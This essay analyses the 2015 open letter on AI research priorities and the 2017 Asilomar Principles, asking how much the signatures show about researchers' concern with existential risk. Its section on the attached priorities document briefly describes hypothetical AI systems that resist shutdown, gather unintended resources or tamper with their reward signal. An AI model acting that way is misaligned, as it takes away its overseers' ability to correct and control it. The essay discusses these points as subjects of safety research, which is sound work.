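# The 2015 Open Letter on AI Research Priorities and the 2017 Asilomar Principles as Evidence of Researchers' Concern

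## How the 2015 letter and the 2017 principles came about

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit then less than a year old, released an open letter titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". Its signatories asked for more research on getting AI systems to do what humans want. In January 2017 FLI brought a larger group to the Asilomar conference grounds in California, and that meeting produced the Asilomar Principles, 23 short statements about how people should develop and use AI. Many of the best-known researchers in the field signed one or both. People who fear an AI catastrophe have since pointed to those signatures as proof that the experts take the danger seriously.

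"The danger" can mean several things here. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, from which humanity might still recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if humanity could never recover. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. It was hypothetical in 2015, and researchers disagreed about whether anyone could build it. A researcher could also worry a good deal about AI for other reasons, since lost jobs, unexplained parole decisions and autonomous weapons were all being discussed at the time.

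### The setting in 2014

AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field before the 2015 letter. In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, ran a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, co-chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Both later sat on the organising committees of FLI's two conferences, and FLI cited the panel in the letter as a forerunner. The subject still had a poor reputation. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's post on the blog Slate Star Codex, includes a story about a postdoc who worked on AI safety in secret so that his professor would not find out, and later learned that the professor had been doing the same. The story is second-hand and may have been embellished.

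In 2014 warnings about advanced AI reached a wide public, mostly through people outside AI research. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine far more capable than people could take control of the future away from humanity if its designers specified its goals badly. He thought the problem of controlling such a machine had to be solved before anyone built one. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could bring about the end of the human race. In October Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, likened work on AI to "summoning the demon", a remark repeated in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

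A more practical reason for researchers to think about consequences was that their methods had begun to work. An article published the same week by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, attributed the letter's timing to rapid progress in image and speech recognition, robotics and self-driving cars. Effects on society that had seemed remote now looked pressing. The same article, which supported the letter, placed human-level AI decades away, "or possibly even centuries".

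FLI grew out of the first of these currents and set out to recruit from the second. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), it officially launched on 24 May 2014 with a public panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on topics ranging from synthetic biology to AI. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists five founders: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran the institute at first. Its stated purpose was to reduce existential risk, and Hawking and Musk sat on its scientific advisory board.

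### Puerto Rico, the letter and the grant

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn helped to pay for it, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre he had co-founded, helped to organise it. The organisers admitted no journalists and allowed nobody to repeat a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put the attendance at roughly 70 researchers and complained that the organisers would not release a full list. FLI has since put one online, and the photo caption on its page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 people.

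The programme on the same page lists five main sessions of about three hours each. One was a general overview, and the others covered the economic effects of AI, the prospects for human-level AI, the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until they far exceed human ability. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in that session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Superintelligence was clearly on the agenda, but someone could attend, and later sign the letter, because of an interest in the other topics.

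FLI had drafted the open letter for the wider research community and circulated it among conference attendees, along with a longer paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark that gave examples of research topics (the priorities document). The letter became public on 11 January, the date of Galef's announcement on FLI's website, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). On the same day, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the full text and reported more than 70 signatures. Newspapers covered the letter on 12 January, which is why some accounts give that date instead.

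The Future of Life Institute's current page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), shows a third date, "Published 28 October, 2015". That cannot be the release date, because the Cambridge centre had posted the same text nine months earlier. The institute's page on the Puerto Rico conference similarly shows 12 October 2015, though the meeting took place in January. Since both dates fall in October, they probably record a rebuilding of the website.

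On 15 January, four days after the release, Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the announcement, in which Musk gave the signatures as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. This is a very early example of someone citing the letter as evidence of researchers' concern. Musk attributed to the signatories only the view that AI safety matters. In a video released with the announcement, which Popular Science quoted in an update to its article, he also spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. That is existential risk in the strict sense, but Musk, though a signatory, was speaking only for himself.

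Researchers who signed the letter in January could apply within weeks for money to work on its subject. According to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) by Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the first round, the round was to distribute about $6 million. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and 37 projects won funding. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. One project, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, concerned how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others concerned AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of AI-driven weapons. Open Philanthropy described the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

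### The Asilomar conference

Two years later, the grant winners were part of the audience. According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), a workshop for grant recipients ran from 3 to 5 January 2017, followed by the main conference, which ran from an evening reception on the 5th to lunchtime on the 8th. Many recipients stayed for the conference. They had a professional stake in the standing of AI safety research, though they presumably cared about the subject before applying for the grants.

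In February 1975, about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) treats FLI's later meeting there as a deliberate use of that model, in which the people who build a technology gather by invitation and draw up principles for it.

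As in Puerto Rico, one of five main sessions dealt with superintelligence. The others covered progress since 2015, economics, human-level AI, and law, policy and ethics. Slate Star Codex thought the mixture was tactical, because researchers could tell colleagues they had come to hear about unemployment and then spend an afternoon on superintelligence. The author judged that the conference had succeeded in making everyone believe that everyone agreed on the value of safety research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". This is one sympathetic participant's impression, but it is a reason to be cautious about any consensus that people express in front of one another.

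Sources disagree about how many people attended. Some accounts say "more than 100", while Blue and Hogan give "over 1000". The lists that Conn published largely settle the matter. The caption to the group photograph and the names of those missing from it come to 157 people, one of them unidentified. The true figure may differ slightly, because the lists include FLI's own staff and volunteers and omit at least one speaker, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. The count is close to the 150 participants reported in IIIM's *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), an article from an Icelandic research institute whose director took part. "Over 1000" looks like a slip for "over 100".

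The lists show that more than half of the 79 people named in the Puerto Rico caption were also at Asilomar, along with many newcomers. The 2017 principles are therefore not a second, independent measure of opinion in the field.

### How the participants chose the principles

Before the Asilomar conference, FLI's organisers went through existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Gizmodo mentions earlier efforts of this kind, including those by the engineers' association IEEE, a standing committee at Stanford University and the White House.

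Next the organisers surveyed the people due to attend, asking for improvements and further principles, and revised the draft heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version, improving some principles, adding several, and sometimes producing two or more competing versions of the same one. Slate Star Codex describes one of these sessions, held over lunch. The author thought most of the drafts were platitudes and found it comical to watch brilliant people argue over them. Participants at some tables rolled their eyes at the exercise, while those at others argued fiercely. The author's own table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, reached agreement easily.

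Finally, the organisers surveyed all attendees on every version of every principle. They kept a principle only if at least 90% supported it, and 23 passed.

The 90% is a share of the conference participants, not of AI researchers in general or of the thousands of people who later signed the list online. If all 157 people on Conn's lists answered the survey, a principle needed support from 142 of them and could pass without the other 15. The participants included economists, lawyers, philosophers, funders and a film actor, so support among the AI researchers in the room could have been lower or higher than 90%. If only some participants answered, the percentage is based on fewer people.

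The threshold also applied to each principle separately. If 90% of a group support each of two statements, at least 80% must support both. The guaranteed overlap falls to 70% with three statements and to zero with ten, so the rule alone does not establish that any participant supported all 23 principles. Most participants probably did support nearly all of them, since people who like one such principle tend to like the next, but this is a guess.

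The high threshold, combined with rival wordings, predictably favored milder text. A pointed version with 80% support would have failed, while a milder version on the same subject with 95% would have passed. Very few people in the room objected to the principles that survived, but that doesn't mean most of them felt strongly about those principles.

FLI's account of the process, its conference page and the page listing the principles give no turnout for the final survey and no level of support for any single principle, and no such figures seem to have come out since. This matters most for Principle 21, which mentions catastrophic and existential risks. At least 90% of the participants supported it by FLI's rule, but nobody outside FLI can tell whether it only just passed or had unanimous support, or whether participants rejected a stronger version.

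The principles were open for signature by 31 January, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures, but the page that now carries the principles, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is dated 11 August. Participants at Asilomar had voted on each version separately, while people who signed online signed the list as a whole.

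## What the two texts ask a signer to accept

Someone who signs an open letter vouches for the sentences in it. The signer may privately believe much more, but the text alone doesn't show whether they do. A useful test for each text is to ask what a researcher would have had to deny to refuse to sign it because of its content.

### The letter itself

The 2015 letter is four paragraphs long, and much of it is description. It opens with two decades of work on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and with successes such as speech recognition and machine translation. It then makes a few claims. It says that AI research is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably increase. The potential benefits, it says, are huge and might even include an end to disease and poverty, and research on how to obtain them "while avoiding potential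 pitfalls" is important. It calls research on making AI systems robust and beneficial "both important and timely", and says people can already pursue some of it.

The 2015 letter's only mention of anything going wrong is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The full text, which the Future of Life Institute still hosts, does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories did not estimate how likely or how large the pitfalls were, and they did not ask anyone to slow down. The "broad consensus" they described was only about AI's progress and growing impact.

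The sentence in the open letter closest to Bostrom's worries is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Readers of *Superintelligence* would recognise the control problem in it, but it also covers ordinary engineering faults, such as a speech recogniser that keeps mishearing people. To reject the letter, a researcher in 2015 would have had to think that AI was stagnating, or that research on its reliability and social effects was pointless or premature, and hardly anyone in the field thought so.

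Some press coverage attributed more to the letter than it said. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* presented the letter alongside Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, but the signatories had not repeated that warning or pledged to rein in AI research. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and the loss of control over AI systems among the concerns "raised in the letter". All three come from the attached priorities document. Popular Science, which called the letter itself "a pretty bloodless affair", correctly placed the material on superintelligence in the attachment.

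### The priorities document

The priorities document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, attached to the 2015 letter, was 12 pages long with references, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. The surviving version has about four pages on short-term topics and nearly three on long-term ones.

The short-term part begins with economic questions about which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how that will affect inequality, and whether policies such as a basic income would help. It then covers law and ethics, including liability, privacy and autonomous weapons. One example is that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

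The rest of the short-term part is computer science, under four headings:

- Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement, provided that its environment meets certain assumptions.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its requirement does not behave badly anyway.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

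"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. The designer tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The designer should have required a clean floor instead. A proof that the robot meets its requirement would not have caught this mistake, because the robot does meet it.

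The long-term part applies the same four headings to much more capable systems. Under validity, the authors discuss "aligning" the values of such systems with human values. They doubt that anyone could write down human preferences in full, since nobody can yet turn even a body of law into a formula for a machine to maximise. A sufficiently capable system trained by reward may also tamper with its reward signal. Under security, they suggest research on "containers" for systems that might behave badly outside them.

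In its section on control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" explains why a system might resist shutdown even without fear or malice. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid deactivation, because a deactivated system leaves the task unfinished. For similar reasons, it may gather resources it was never meant to have. Researchers call a system that does not resist shutdown or changes to its goals "corrigible", and the paper describes work on such systems as tractable and useful. It repeatedly cites Bostrom, who had made much the same arguments.

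Some AI researchers hope to build systems that surpass humans in most cognitive tasks. The authors argue that if the probability of their succeeding in the foreseeable future is "non-negligible", some research on keeping such systems robust and beneficial is worthwhile now. They acknowledge that estimates vary widely, but they think few people would confidently call the probability negligible, given the record of such predictions, which includes the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They add that the probability need not be high to justify a "modest investment" in research, just as people insure their homes although most homes never burn down.

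The comparison with fire insurance is inexact because a householder insures against a loss, whereas the probability in the document is that researchers will build the AI they are trying to build, which most of them would call a success. The argument therefore also needs a probability of serious harm if they succeed, and the document gives no figure for this. In the passages on control, the reasons for concern are mostly introduced with the words "it has been argued that". A researcher who put the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand could accept all of this and agree that a few million dollars would be well spent.

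### The panel's scepticism

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss the intelligence explosion last, mostly by quoting others. One quotation comes from Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project to follow the effects of AI. In it, Horvitz described a concern that superintelligences might not act "in accordance with human wishes" and would threaten humanity, and then asked whether such outcomes were possible. The attachment quotes this as an open question, and nothing else in it comes as close to existential risk.

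The other quotation comes from the 2008–09 AAAI panel. It begins with "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and goes on to a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

The panel had been more sceptical than this excerpt suggests. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panellists were broadly sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and any "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The priorities document quotes this passage in a section about control but replaces the words about loss of control with an ellipsis. The subgroup concerned also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

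The panel's report was more than five years old when the letter came out. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides with the same title as the Puerto Rico session in which he spoke, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". He reported that sentiment had since changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception had started to work. This is one well-placed observer's impression, but it does make the panel a poor guide to opinion in 2015. Still, the letter cites the panel with approval, so it is hardly a statement that the panel's scepticism was mistaken.

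### Whether a signature covered the attachment

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who wrote the attachment, later wrote as if signing the letter meant endorsing it. They stated in the version published in *AI Magazine* at the end of 2015 that the letter had collected over 8,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". Russell and Tegmark (2015), replying to a think-tank report that had portrayed people like them as Luddites, wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, this one and another on autonomous weapons.

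The letter's wording supports them up to a point. It refers to the attachment as a source of "many examples" of research that can help society benefit from AI, so a signer who had opened the attachment and thought the long-term half was nonsense should have hesitated to sign. But a signer could agree that a question deserves study without agreeing with a particular answer. A researcher can want someone to work out how a machine might come to resist shutdown and still expect the work to show that the problem is easily avoided. The authors also warned readers three times not to treat their examples as an exhaustive list.

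The surviving January version is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", 12 days after the letter's release. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported more than 4,000 signatures by 18 January, so thousands of people signed before that version existed.

The revisions were probably small. The campaign seems to have described the earlier file, and its summary has the same four kinds of robustness on the same pages. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor and one of the first signatories, mentioned both short-term and long-term priorities in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*. AFP had mentioned the loss of control by 12 January. None of these accounts mentioned the insurance argument or the quotation from the panel, so the version the first signatories saw may or may not have included them.

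According to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), Dewey was excited that research of the kind his institute had promoted was gaining "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". The letter supports that modest claim, since its signatories treated long-term safety as a legitimate research subject, which not everyone in the field had done before.

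### The Asilomar Principles

Signers of the Asilomar Principles accepted a much longer list. The Future of Life Institute arranges the 23 principles in three groups. Five on "Research Issues" cover funding, cooperation and avoiding races between developers. Thirteen on "Ethics and Values" cover subjects including safety, privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. The last five, Principles 19 to 23, come under "Longer-term Issues" and contain all the explicit references to superintelligence and existential risk.

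People disagreed about how strictly to interpret a signature on the Asilomar principles. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, wanted a principle requiring developers to disclose the purpose and workings of advanced AI systems. He declined to sign the principles without one, writing in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) that signing "indicates acceptance of this omission". The philosopher Patrick Lin said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he had signed because the principles seemed to point in the right direction, though clarifying them would take work. If most signers were like Lin, a signature is weak evidence that the signer agreed with any one principle.

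Principle 19 notes the lack of consensus and concludes that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". A signer cannot declare superintelligence impossible but may still think it unlikely or centuries away. Taken literally, the principle also rules out confidence that there is no upper limit. Hibbard took Principles 19 and 20 to describe AI's "unlimited potential". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with Principle 19 but told the Future of Life Institute that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI. Neither idea is in the wording, though Weld was probably right about what some of the principle's supporters had in mind.

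Principle 20 calls for care and resources to match the "profound change in the history of life" that advanced AI might bring, and that change might be for the better.

Under Principle 22, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", regardless of anyone's estimate of the risk. This is the firmest demand in the group, but a researcher who expects that nobody will ever build such a system can agree to it without conceding anything.

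Principle 23 is the only one that names superintelligence. Under it, developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not just one country or company. Signers accept this condition but need not think superintelligence dangerous. Lin told Conn that the principle might be the most ambitious of all, since someone would first have to find out which ideals people share.

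### Principle 21 and expected impact

Principle 21, headed "Risks", matters most to how people have used the signatures: "Risks posed by AI systems, especially catastrophic or existential risks ..."

In the usual technical sense, the expected impact of a risk is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The principle contains no probability, so each signer has to supply one. Suppose that the harm is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. A researcher who puts the probability at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, arrives at

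0.00000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 expected deaths.

A researcher who puts it at 5% arrives at

0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000 expected deaths.

Their results differ by a factor of five million. The first researcher could conclude that extinction from AI deserves about as much effort as a minor industrial hazard, and the second that it is among the most urgent problems in the world. Both can sign Principle 21 in good faith, and a reader could not tell their signatures apart. Even someone who puts the probability at zero can sign, because the principle only requires effort commensurate with the expected impact, which would then be zero.

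Lin used his figure of 0.000001% to make a different point, which Conn (2017) repeated in a discussion of the principle in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*. Lin worried that multiplying enormous stakes by even a remote probability produces alarming results, so that large numbers "break the math". Counting only people now alive, his figure gives 80 expected deaths, which would not alarm disaster planners. The result becomes alarming only if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. With a quadrillion future lives, an arbitrary number but not an unusually large one in this literature, the same probability gives an expected loss of 10 million. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used the same multiplication to defend the principle. He told Conn that even a small probability becomes "very impactful"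 once multiplied by everyone it would affect.

Lin agreed with the principle "in general" but also objected that "commensurate" is undefined. It could refer to the probability of a harm, its severity, or both combined. The words "expected impact" suggest the combination, at least to readers used to decision theory. But in everyday English, the expected impact of an event can mean how bad people expect it to be if it happens. On that reading, both researchers in the example would owe the maximum effort, because extinction is equally severe in both cases. Since nobody defined the phrase, signers may have agreed to different things.

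Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found Principle 21 too weak. One of his objections was that it leaves out tractability, meaning how much progress people can make on a problem. Suppose one risk has an expected toll of 1,000 lives and nobody can do anything about it, while another has an expected toll of 100 and a cheap remedy. Under Principle 21, the first risk should get more effort. Soares thought attention should instead be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention", which here favors the second. His correction is sound, but we learn little from it about what signers believed about AI.

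His other, related objection is that the principle omits the claim that many ways of designing superhumanly capable AI, "including the default methods", pose appreciable existential risks. For Soares, this claim was the reason to worry. Without it, a signer can assume that ordinary engineering will produce a safe system and that existential risk arises only in exotic cases.

He offered Conn a version with "more teeth". It says that the development of machines that match or exceed human ability to learn and plan across many domains, "if mishandled, poses enormous global accident risks" and therefore "calls for extraordinary care". It also says that researchers should build enough trust among themselves that nobody feels pressure to cut corners on safety. Although this version does not contain the word "existential", a signature on it would have been better evidence of concern, because it states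 the size of the danger instead of leaving that to each signer. The warning is still conditional, and a researcher who thought such machines were centuries away could have signed it, but one who thought they would be easy to control could not have.

Even so, Principle 21 has substance. The 2015 letter mentions "potential pitfalls", while two years later an overlapping group of people endorsed a principle about "catastrophic or existential risks". It singles out those risks with the word "especially" and uses the verb "must", which appears in only two other principles (13, on liberty and privacy, and 22), while nearly all the rest use "should". The contrast with 2009 is even sharper, because members of the AAAI panel then wanted to reassure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Both of that panel's chairs were among the Asilomar organisers, and a principle was kept only if at least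 90% of the participants supported it.

Agreeing to mention a danger also implies that it is worth mentioning. Nobody would sign a statement that the risks posed by cinemas, especially existential risks, must receive planning in proportion to their expected impact, although it would be just as true. Weld endorsed Principle 21 but told Conn that it made him uneasy, because he detected "an implicit premise" that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. His unease suggests that at least one signer read more into the principle than its literal content. That he signed anyway suggests that a signature does not prove belief in that premise.

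The principles commit a signer to somewhat more when read together. People who signed online accepted the whole list, including Principle 19, and someone who avoids strong assumptions about the limits of AI cannot easily treat superintelligence as impossible, which would be the simplest reason to put its expected impact at zero. A signer can still hold that superintelligence would be harmless, but anyone less certain than that has agreed that some planning is needed.

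## Who signed, and what signatories said they meant

Much of the leadership of AI research signed the 2015 letter, which can make it informative even though its text is mild. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all signed. So did Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook; Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google. Other signatories included Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI; Horvitz, a former AAAI president; Selman; Weld; and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

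The Future of Life Institute displays these names in a list of 86 prominent signatories. The list also includes Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the astronomer Martin Rees and the geneticist George Church, none of whom worked in AI research. Another ten of the 86 came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, both of which already studied AI risk. Neither group's signatures help show what the field thought, since the first group worked outside it and the second was already known to be concerned.

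### Counting the signatures

The letter had over 70 signatures when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted it on 11 January 2015, and thousands within a week. When *AI Magazine* printed it in the winter 2015 issue, the editor put the total at nearly 7,000. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave "over 8,000" in the same issue, perhaps because they updated their article later. The text of the Future of Life Institute's page still gives "over 8,000", but the counter beside it shows 11,251.

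No published count separates AI researchers from the other signatories of the 2015 letter. The editor's note in *AI Magazine* mentions "many AAAI Fellows", senior researchers whom the society elects, but gives no number. It also reports the occupations signatories gave, which include journalist, artist, filmmaker, teacher, student and health-care professional.

The Future of Life Institute says it verifies published signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them. These checks help show that a signature is genuine but do not establish that the signer works in AI.

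The institute did publish a split between researchers and other signers for the 2017 principles. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported more than 800 signers in January 2017. Soon afterwards, Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300, of whom 880 were AI or robotics researchers. The page that carries the principles has an old total in its text, but its counter shows a newer total of 5,720. This matches the breakdown in the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, which lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others.

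| Source of the count | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Total | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo, early 2017 | 880 | about 1,420 | nearly 2,300 | about 38% |
| Future of Life Institute, older text | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 | 34% |
| *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | 31% |

The share of signers in the researcher category fell because only about 27% of the roughly 3,400 people who signed after Gizmodo's count were in it. Saying that "5,720 experts" endorsed the principles would therefore overstate the number by a factor of about three, and this error grew as more people signed.

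The figure of 1,797 researchers is imprecise because the Future of Life Institute divides the names into "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers" without defining either category on the page. Signers probably classified themselves. If so, a master's student with one robotics project could count the same as the head of DeepMind.

Several people who signed the 2015 letter also signed the 2017 principles. GeekWire names Hassabis among the 2017 signers, and the encyclopedia article names Russell, Bengio, LeCun and Sutskever. None of these accounts names Hinton or Etzioni. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times article, reports that Etzioni attended the conference, which does not establish that he signed the principles. Both men certainly signed the 2015 letter, but citing either as a signer of the principles would require finding his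 name on the full list.

A bigger problem is that an open list doesn't show what share of researchers signed. The 1,797 AI and robotics researchers on the list would be 18% of the field if it had 10,000 researchers in 2017, but under 4% if it had 50,000. Both totals are made up for illustration, and the real one depends on who counts as a researcher, which the list doesn't define. A survey starts from a known group, so its readers can at least see how many did not answer.

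An open list also doesn't record refusals. Someone who read the principles and thought them foolish is missing from it, as is someone who never heard of them. The public knows that Hibbard declined to sign only because he published his reasons. This is less of a problem for the thirteen famous names, since it matters that Hinton or LeCun signed anything at all. But even there, readers see only the eminent people who agreed. It would be useful to know how many others FLI approached and what they answered.

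### What the letter's organisers told the press

Within days of the letter's release, journalists and organisers disagreed publicly about what it meant. Popular Science criticised BBC News and CNET for presenting it as a call to rein in AI research and protect humanity from machines. It said neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, then interviewed two people closely involved in it.

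Selman, who had contributed to both the letter and the priorities document, said the purpose was partly to calm the fears the press was spreading, while raising nearer problems. He wanted research on systems that pursue a broad goal in ways their designers did not anticipate. An AI takeover was "one angle that you could worry about", he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should study it as a pure research question, the way theoretical physicists might study a cosmic cataclysm.

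Selman doubted a sudden takeoff because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so a machine with vastly more computing power may be able to handle only slightly larger ones. He said people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood this better than newcomers.

Krakovna, the other interviewee, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial systems. On her account, the letter was partly a defence of the field's reputation, so even a researcher who had no fear of AI had a good reason to sign it.

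These statements are strong evidence about the letter because they came from insiders within days of its release. But both speakers were trying to calm public fears and had reason to play down the alarming parts. In an update after Musk announced his $10 million, the Popular Science writer conceded having underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence. Selman's "us" therefore can't refer to everyone behind the letter, and FLI's stated purpose included existential risk from the start.

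Tegmark reportedly wanted common ground between people who worried about superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who felt that others were maligning their field. The list of signatories suggests that he found it. Metz describes a dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house in November 2014 at which a group from Facebook, including LeCun, tried and failed to convince Musk that he was wrong about the dangers of AI. LeCun and Musk were then both among the early signatories of the 2015 letter. Nothing in their later statements suggests that either man changed his mind over the winter, so the letter probably left their disagreement unresolved.

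### What signers of the principles emphasised

After Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute interviewed signatories about why they had signed. I find the answers about particular principles most useful, because general answers tend to be as vague as the list itself. For example, Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, said she had signed to support more careful thinking about the technology, a reason almost anyone could give.

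The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published comments from nine signatories beside its account of how the principles came about. None of them chose Principle 21. Walsh and the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon chose the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, and Walsh stressed that the weapons that worried him used "stupid AI". Bengio chose shared prosperity, arguing that people in unequal and violent societies are more likely to misuse AI. An IBM executive chose privacy. Each of them gave a longer interview, so the selection may reflect FLI's wish for variety more than the signatories' priorities. The comments do show that people with many different concerns could sign the same list.

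Weld, who endorsed Principle 21 despite its "implicit premise", explained his unease at more length than anyone else. He expected machines to become superhuman at specific tasks long before they became generally intelligent. He thought the immediate danger lay in how much power people gave them, and said that narrow systems, "foolishly deployed, could be catastrophic". As an example, he told Conn that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo "can't hurt anyone", though it was far more intelligent than the automated system that lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

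Weld applauded research on more general AI but feared that the subject distracted people from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. He took catastrophe seriously, but not the kind most people have in mind when they cite his signature. He can accurately be counted among the signatories concerned about catastrophic risk, but not among those concerned about extinction.

Selman told Conn that Principle 21 was "very reasonable". He said AI scientists disagreed about the size of the risk, but he was "quite certain it's not zero", and even a small probability of a very serious outcome deserved attention. He added that not everybody should work on it, "but the subcommunity should". In 2015 he had wanted "a few people" on the problem. His tone had become graver over the two years, but his practical recommendation had grown only a little.

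Yampolskiy went much further, telling Conn that nothing could be more important than avoiding the extermination of humanity. In his comment for FLI, he argued that AI safety should copy cryptography, where researchers design for the worst case. He said people should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that, since they lose little if they turn out to be wrong. They could lose a good deal if the preparations were expensive, however, which is the question Principle 21 was supposed to settle. Weld and Yampolskiy had both signed the 2015 letter as well, so their records as signatories are identical.

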